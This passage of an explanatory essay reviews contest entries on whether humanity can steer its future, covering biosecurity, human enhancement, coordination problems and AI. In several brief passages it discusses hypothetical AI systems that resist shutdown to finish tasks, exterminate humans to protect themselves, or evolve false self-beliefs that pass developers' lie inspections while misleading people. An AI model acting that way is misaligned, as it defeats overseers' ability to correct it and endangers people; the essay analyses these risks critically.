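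His model of open science has two difficulties. First, private companies build the leading AI systems, and outsiders need their cooperation to study unreleased ones. President Trump's executive order, which Transformer also reported, set up only a voluntary arrangement for evaluating advanced models and giving the government early access to them. Second, in biology, publishing enough detail for everyone to check a danger could also help somebody create it.

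### Why Dewey put engineered organisms first

In 2014 Dewey thought biological engineering was probably the more urgent of his two subjects. AI seemed far from learning broadly from human culture or automating its own research, while biologists were already making new harmful organisms. He described escapes from the highest-security laboratories as "shockingly common" and feared that it might soon be too late to regulate new techniques. He found the danger from AI more puzzling, because even understanding it well might not lead to an attractive policy, so he wanted work on it to start early too.

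He posed a good scientific question. Natural mutation has never produced an organism that wiped out humanity. Such organisms may be extremely rare, or they may be common among designs that evolution cannot easily reach. The historical record is a poor guide, because nobody would be here to record it if one had appeared.

Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, would be a design of the unreachable kind. In July 2026, the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* reported on a paper suggesting that most antibiotics would not work against them. However, Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* calls weapons based on engineered pathogens unproven and their feasibility unclear. That is a reason to doubt some forecasts of terrorism, but it does less to answer Dewey, who was worried about accidents, which require no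 weapon or attacker.

His point about funding also holds up. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on biosecurity, describes new companies that raised between $4 million and $30 million for defenses against biological threats, but says it is unclear who will pay for their products. The usual answer is government, but the proposed US budget for 2026 would cut $361 million from BARDA, which funds medical defenses. Preventing an outbreak benefits everyone, so few customers have a reason to pay for it.

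Dewey's ranking has held up less well. In a January 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability. If he is right, AI could help people make the organisms that worried Dewey, and it no longer makes sense to treat AI as a separate, more distant problem.

### Estep and Hoekstra's case for better minds

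Estep and Hoekstra were directors of Harvard's Personal Genome Project, which collects and shares human genetic data, and had founded the Mind First Foundation to study and improve the mind. They saw climate change, poverty and the dangers of AI as symptoms of the limits of human minds. Their main evidence was that modern science began less than 500 years ago, although people have probably been able to do science for at least 50,000 years.

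They attribute the delay to the energy that thinking requires. An adult brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses more than 20 percent of its energy. Copying other people usually takes less effort than finding things out, so evolution favored minds that stick to convention. It may also have favored self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that animals that deceive one another also get better at spotting deceit, and that an individual who believes his own lie gives fewer signs of lying.

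The brains that produced modern science after 1543 were much the same as those that had failed to produce it before, so something other than biology must have changed. This weakens the argument from history. Marc, a fellow entrant, thought humans were fairly good at science, citing a probe that reached Saturn within seconds of its predicted time after a ten-year journey. He added that search engines and mathematical software already extend the mind.

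Estep and Hoekstra concluded that AI could be only as safe as its makers' minds allowed. An AI might judge humans to be irrational and aggressive and exterminate them to protect itself. Its makers could build in friendliness or a dependence on human caretakers, but these constraints would have to be perfect, and imperfect people would design them. Estep and Hoekstra thought the fear of extermination showed that humans were the deeper problem, since an AI that judged risk well would be reacting to a real human threat.

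Dewey's account of intermediate goals undermines that last step. A machine that needs to stay switched on to finish its task has a reason to resist humans no matter how wise they are, and wiser humans might be quicker to switch it off. The point about designers is stronger, although a group can catch mistakes that each member would miss, so its members don't all have to be perfect.

The second conclusion was that engineers should not copy the human brain. A copy would inherit human self-deception, and nobody could predict what a self-deceiving mind would do with superhuman intelligence. It might improve its grasp of reality as it improved itself, or it might pursue unreasonable goals more effectively.

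Most present AI systems are not copies of brains, but they could acquire the same fault in another way. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Trivers's idea to AI directly. If developers inspect the internal beliefs of AI systems and reject systems that lie, they may favor systems with false beliefs about themselves, which would pass the inspection and still mislead people. *The Selfish Machine* summarizes an argument by Zador and LeCun, who saw no reason to expect human drives for dominance in machines that natural selection did not produce. Selection among AI systems could weaken this argument, and so could the intermediate goals that Dewey described.

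### Can people improve faster than AI?

Estep and Hoekstra were nearly as cautious about enhancing people as about building machines. They thought greater intelligence without better judgment could be dangerous, just as heroin gives immediate happiness at the expense of everything else. They therefore proposed to improve long-term rationality first, a set of traits that included empathy, concern for the group and skill at predicting distant consequences. The work would start with research on mental illness, and genetics and links between brains and machines might later take people beyond the normal range.

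Estep and Hoekstra dismissed education as too slow because it takes over two decades, but any genetic change made before birth would also take about two decades to produce an adult, after years of trials. AI developers release new models within months, so if AI is as dangerous as the essay suggests, enhanced humans would probably arrive too late to design it.

The essay gives no timetable or method for improving human minds. When another entrant asked how anyone could raise ability above normal, Estep and Hoekstra cited a news story about a man who had gained mathematical talent after a brain injury. The entrant also asked how to distinguish making people smarter from making them agree with a political program. Estep and Hoekstra replied that such questions needed great deliberation, and they called for an open, civilian and international project that "would dwarf the space race", so that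 secret and military organizations would not control enhancement.

A quicker approach is to use AI to improve human judgment. Forethought suggests AI-assisted moral reflection before the world makes irreversible decisions. This could begin with existing brains, and it serves the purpose that Estep and Hoekstra put first. But it also raises their worry about designers again, because people would have to use the same minds that needed the AI's advice to judge whether the AI was trustworthy.

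Estep seems to have moved in this direction. He gave his first public talk on AI safety in 2008 and later became chief safety officer of the company Ruya AI. For a panel titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, after a book warning against superintelligent AI, he announced a talk on "Why we might need advanced AI to save us from doomers". The Mind First Foundation, which sponsored the panel, also hosted *AI Safety Salon with Steve Omohundro*. Dewey had cited Omohundro's paper on the basic drives of AI systems. Estep now describes his work as increasingly focused on biodefense, AI safety and combinations of the two, the two subjects Dewey had picked out in 2014.

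## Essays that doubted how far humanity can or should steer

Most of the plans described so far need many people to act together for a long time. Robin Hanson, whose essay "Look Hard, Then Steer Slightly" won a special commendation, thought people rarely manage this. He expected that humanity would probably do very little to steer its future, so he advised it to work hard at foreseeing what will happen if it does nothing.

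### Hanson's swimmer

Hanson posted the opening of his essay in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*. It compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a wide, fast river at night, with the sound of rough water ahead. She should identify the places she could plausibly reach, guess what lies just under the surface, and start before it is too late. Wishing for a different river gains her nothing, and she shouldn't head for the most attractive spot in view, because the current puts most places out of reach.

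Hanson thinks humanity is in this position because it coordinates badly, and worse over larger areas and longer times. It has no world government, and its organizations rarely plan more than ten years ahead. He also claims that the world today is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. This claim is only about deliberate influence. A farmer who cleared a forest to feed her children changed the landscape for centuries, but she wasn't trying to shape the distant future. If deliberate efforts to do so have so little effect, a forecast that ignores them should be close to the truth.

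He also says that seeing the rock is hard and deciding which way to swim is easy. *Reflecting on Steering Pitfalls and History*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes nearly the opposite view. Its examples are the French Revolution and the communist states, where revolutionaries identified real corruption and then built systems with abuses of their own. The post concludes that people find it easier to see obstacles than to get round them "without sinking on other obstacles".

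Climate change is also a problem for Hanson's argument, since scientists saw the danger decades ago. He could reply that choosing a direction is still easy, and that the trouble lies in getting billions of people to move in it together. In The Politic's *Robin Hanson, One [Futurist] to Rule Them All*, a later profile, he complains that futurists think of the future as "hard to foresee" when they should think of it as "hard to influence". If so, trying harder to foresee the future will not help much with dangers that everyone can already see.

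Hanson later explored one possible future in detail in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). It imagines a world in which engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Such a model could do a person's job, and once models became cheap they would undercut human workers. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that he wanted to prove that someone could say a lot about a concrete scenario by working it out carefully. He did prove that, but a detailed scenario can still be the wrong one, and engineers built the AI systems that actually arrived without scanning brains.

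His advice that the swimmer should look before she swims, but not wait too long, is hard to apply. Waiting is sensible only if she knows roughly how far off the rocks are, and at night she doesn't. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, because people would know more later and could use the resources for something else in the meantime. Dewey had wanted research on those risks to start early. Chatbots built on large language models reached the general public about three years after the interview, which left less time for late starters than Hanson seemed to assume.

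### Has anyone steered on purpose?

In the forum discussion of Hanson's *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly*, fellow entrant Marc Séguin proposed imagining history rerun from 1900, without wild cards such as asteroid strikes. Séguin asked whether most versions of the 20th century would end with about six billion people, cheap computers, cars running on fossil fuels and almost no use of nuclear weapons in war. If the plausible alternatives vary widely, Séguin suggested, people have more power to steer than Hanson allows.

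A wide range of outcomes might only show how much accidents matter, though. The First World War might have begun differently, or not at all, if the Archduke's driver had taken another road in Sarajevo, but nobody who wanted a peaceful century could have known that the route mattered.

Cases of deliberate global action are a better test. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a vaccination campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported during the Cold War. A commenter on *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the worldwide moratorium on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both efforts took place without a world government, and the world would have been noticeably worse if nobody had acted.

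So Hanson is too pessimistic about coordination, but his advice to steer slightly holds up quite well. Both campaigns dealt with one visible hazard, and the remedy was cheap for what it achieved (the commenter calls the CFC solution "not-that-expensive"). Governments did not have to agree on what a good society looks like. The campaigns also promised benefits within the lifetimes of the people paying for them, so they do not contradict what Hanson says about distant ancestors. A danger that is expensive to prevent, or that mainly threatens people not yet born, would be a much harder test of coordination.

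### De Neufville and the cost of survival

Robert de Neufville, a writer associated with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also thought coordination was the main difficulty. His essay "One Cannot Live in the Cradle Forever" is not on FQXi's list of winners, but Rick Searle quoted it at length in a review of his favorite entries. De Neufville argued that if humanity were a single person with everybody's knowledge and abilities, it could avoid nuclear war and environmental disaster fairly easily, but it consists of billions of people with different interests. All of them would benefit from a lower risk of extinction, but each would rather that others made the sacrifices needed to reduce it.

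Economists call this a collective action problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 countries can each spend $1 billion on preventing pandemics, and that every billion spent is worth $50 million to each country:

one country pays: it spends $1 billion and gets back $50 million

all 100 pay: each spends $1 billion and gets back 100 × $50 million = $5 billion

Everyone is far better off if all the countries pay, but each country saves $950 million by dropping out, whatever the others do. This calculation also leaves out future generations, who have the most to lose and cannot contribute. De Neufville quotes Jason Matheny, who studies extinction risk, as calling such risks "market failures".

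De Neufville was also pessimistic because we hear from no other civilizations. If civilizations like ours are common, this silence may mean that they seldom last long. Dewey objected that our own existence cannot show that civilizations are common, because only a civilization could raise the question. De Neufville conceded the point but still saw theoretical reasons to worry. His case for action doesn't depend on this argument, since nuclear weapons are dangerous whether or not other civilizations have existed.

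De Neufville thought governments would agree on a common program only if people around the world demanded one, because without public pressure governments mostly serve well-funded lobbies. He thought this pressure would make them change regulations and the incentives that individuals face. One commenter replied that better models of government already exist on paper, but nations are unwilling to adopt them. De Neufville admitted that he was not sure how to overcome this, and suggested raising public awareness.

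But pressure suffers from the same problem it is supposed to solve, because each citizen would rather leave the campaigning to others. Awareness may not lead to action either. A commenter on Hitterdale's *A Rope over an Abyss* recalled hearing about global warming in ecology lectures thirty years earlier. The commenter's family later watched Al Gore's film about it and worried, "and then life went on".

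Hanson takes humanity's weak coordination as given and plans within it, while de Neufville wants to strengthen it. The eradication of smallpox and the phase-out of CFCs give de Neufville some support. The example of the family in front of the television is closer to Hanson's view that people respond mostly to the world around them.

Hanson does favor better institutions. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people would vote on goals and bet on which policies would achieve them. If traders expected an agreed index of national welfare to reach 62 with a proposed law and 58 without it, the law would pass. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reported that several cryptocurrency organizations and an Indian health agency were testing the idea. Futarchy may suit ordinary policy better than questions of human survival, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity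 will die out.

### Hitterdale's order of priorities

Laurence Hitterdale, who trained as a philosopher, won the other special commendation. He argued that the quality of human life had stayed much the same through most of history but would probably soon change. Humanity could die out, or it could achieve some of its oldest dreams, with much longer lives and machines that end drudgery and scarcity.

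He cited two estimates to show that scholars took the danger seriously. The philosopher John Leslie had put the chance of human extinction in the next five centuries at at least about 30 percent. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave "our present civilization on Earth" no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Rees later said that many colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely and considered him an optimist.

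These were personal judgments of their time, and they concern different events. If the risk is the same every year, Leslie's figure works out at about 7 percent per century:

1 − 0.70^(1/5) ≈ 0.07

Rees's figure of around 50 percent for a single century is for the collapse of civilization, which the species could survive. Hitterdale also had reason to doubt that the risk is constant, since he thought the present century was unusually dangerous.

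Hitterdale drew two principles from this: preventing bad outcomes has to come before bringing about good ones, and plans must rely on human character as it is now. The first applies even to successes such as long lives or machines cleverer than people, which could turn out badly if they arrived before humanity had sorted out its problems or set up controls. The second rules out Estep and Hoekstra's hope of improving human minds first.

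Taken strictly, the priority rule would forbid almost everything, because a little more effort could always make some disaster less likely. It makes more sense as advice to build the controls before the machine. Even this works only if everyone waits, because a cautious developer who holds back alone may let a reckless one take the lead. This is de Neufville's collective action problem.

In the discussion of Hitterdale's essay, Bolognesi said he saw no reason to expect a stable and prosperous future after one dangerous transition. He expected more upheavals, perhaps as people colonized space or met alien life. If each carried an independent 10 percent risk of extinction (an invented figure), humanity would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five (0.9⁵) and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. On this view, prevention has to be permanent, and humanity cannot put off every benefit until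 the danger has passed.

Hitterdale's practical suggestions would fit that role fairly well. He wanted backup systems in case complex ones failed, and he expected a global effort on climate change to create institutions and habits of mind that later problems would also require. When Dewey proposed writing responsibilities to future generations into law, Hitterdale agreed that nobody could rely on persuading people again and again. Although he thought human survival was at stake, he also suggested small steps that one person could take. He recommended *Now for the Long Term*, a report by the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations, as a starting point, and said that people like him could support the efforts of nearby cities in the C40 climate network and press other cities to adopt similar measures.

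### Hidden steering

Steven Kaas and Steve Rayhawk, who had studied the economics of self-improving AI, worried less about whether people could steer than about the damage they might do by trying. In their essay, which won no prize, they define steering broadly, as any process that moves the future toward some states and away from others and adjusts as conditions change. Such a process does not need a mind, so natural selection may qualify, as may the market, where some firms succeed and others fail.

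People who replace part of an ecosystem or a society with something engineered often discover too late that the old part did a job nobody had noticed. Kaas and Rayhawk feared that this could happen to morality. Some mixture of processes produced the moral sense behind any vision of a good future, and keeps it sound. A project to realize the vision could destroy those processes, and the people in charge could then no longer tell that they had gone wrong. The revolutions in the Effective Altruism Forum post look like examples, since the post attributes much of the abuse in communist states to certainty about the vision. Hossenfelder's feedback loop carries a milder version of the risk, because it could leave out values that people live by but never enter in a questionnaire.

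To find hidden steering processes, Kaas and Rayhawk proposed looking for "factorizations", ways of dividing all the possible states of the world into a steering part and a steered part that partly influence each other. A room with a thermostat can illustrate the idea (the example is invented). The steering part is the heater switch, and the steered part is the temperature, T. At each step the switch moves first and then the temperature changes:

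switch: on if T is below 19°C, off if T is above 21°C, otherwise as before

temperature: up 1°C if the switch is on, down 1°C if it is off

Whether the room starts at 10°C or 30°C, its temperature ends up moving between 18°C and 22°C. If the switch jams, the temperature keeps rising or falling. An observer who knew nothing about thermostats could work out from this pattern that the switch was steering the temperature.

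Someone may also open a window whenever the air gets stale, which the two rules don't account for. An engineer who seals the windows to save heat will control the temperature better but remove the only control on air quality, and the temperature readings won't show the mistake.

Real societies are far harder to divide up. Even a toy world of 20 on-off variables allows 1,048,574 (2²⁰ − 2) ways to sort them into a steering group and a steered group. Kaas and Rayhawk wanted, in principle, to consider every possible state of the observable universe and every way of dividing those states. One reader called this impractical. Another, with experience in social science, said that researchers found it very hard to isolate the factors in human decisions. This reader added that famous psychology experiments on obedience had not produced measurements that reliably predicted behavior elsewhere, and that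 economics did better only because it could start from prices.

A third reader pointed out that morals and economic conditions shape each other. Weber had emphasized the influence of morals on economic conditions, and Marx the reverse. This is a smaller problem than measurement, because the room and the thermostat also affect each other. An observer can read the temperature off a thermometer, but she has to use her own moral judgment to tell whether a process keeps moral judgment sound, and the process may have shaped hers.

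Even without the method, the warning is a useful reason to prefer small, easily reversed changes, such as Searle's experimental communities, over a single plan for everybody. It is less helpful in an emergency. The reader with experience of social science asked when an impending threat to humanity would justify the risk of an engineered moral vision. Kaas and Rayhawk answered in general terms that people can reduce the risk but never eliminate it.

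### Unplaced entries on AI

Aguirre and colleagues wrote in their introduction to the contest book that threats from AI had "barely even entered serious public discussion". Despite its title, Cristinel Stoica's "The 'I' and the Robot" is a plea for tolerance and intellectual humility, and readers took it as a defense of freedom. Stoica also distrusted utopian visions. A fellow entrant replied that a world where everyone may organize as they like is itself one.

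De Neufville discussed AI more directly in a comment on another entry, a short story in which people keep AI systems under control by giving them no purposes of their own. He doubted that this would be enough, because an AI might still pursue a human-given purpose so effectively that nobody could stop it.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on copying brains into computers, wanted people to become adaptable enough to meet new challenges without relying entirely on AI. He thought AI extensions of human thinking would repeat its limitations. In his book, Hanson assumed that brains could be copied and described cheap copies competing for people's jobs, but Koene saw the technology as a way for each person to keep up.

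Benjamin Pope was concerned with changes that nobody could undo. In the discussion of *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree*, he argued that those who fall behind in ordinary economic competition can recover, since large countries that suffered badly from Western expansion are now catching up, but that a small elite of AI systems or enhanced humans might pull so far ahead that the others could never catch up. Pope thought that AI systems that destroyed or absorbed the rest of humanity would probably not count as an existential risk, provided that things went well for a very long time afterward. Bostrom's full definition allows this, since it refers to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, but the judgment makes sense only if the successors' lives are worth as much as ours.

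Pope thought that lasting conflict, or one group ruling the others, would be a very bad outcome. To prevent it, he wanted societies to agree on a few firm norms now and keep them at least until space colonization was fairly well developed. The norms would ban interstellar war and runaway colonization and limit inequality in access to enhancement. He believed that liberal and social democracies could manage this without becoming totalitarian, but he accepted that parts of the system would have to be "quite rigid". Kaas and Rayhawk's warning applies most directly to this rigidity, because it would make the norms hard to correct if they turned out to be mistaken.
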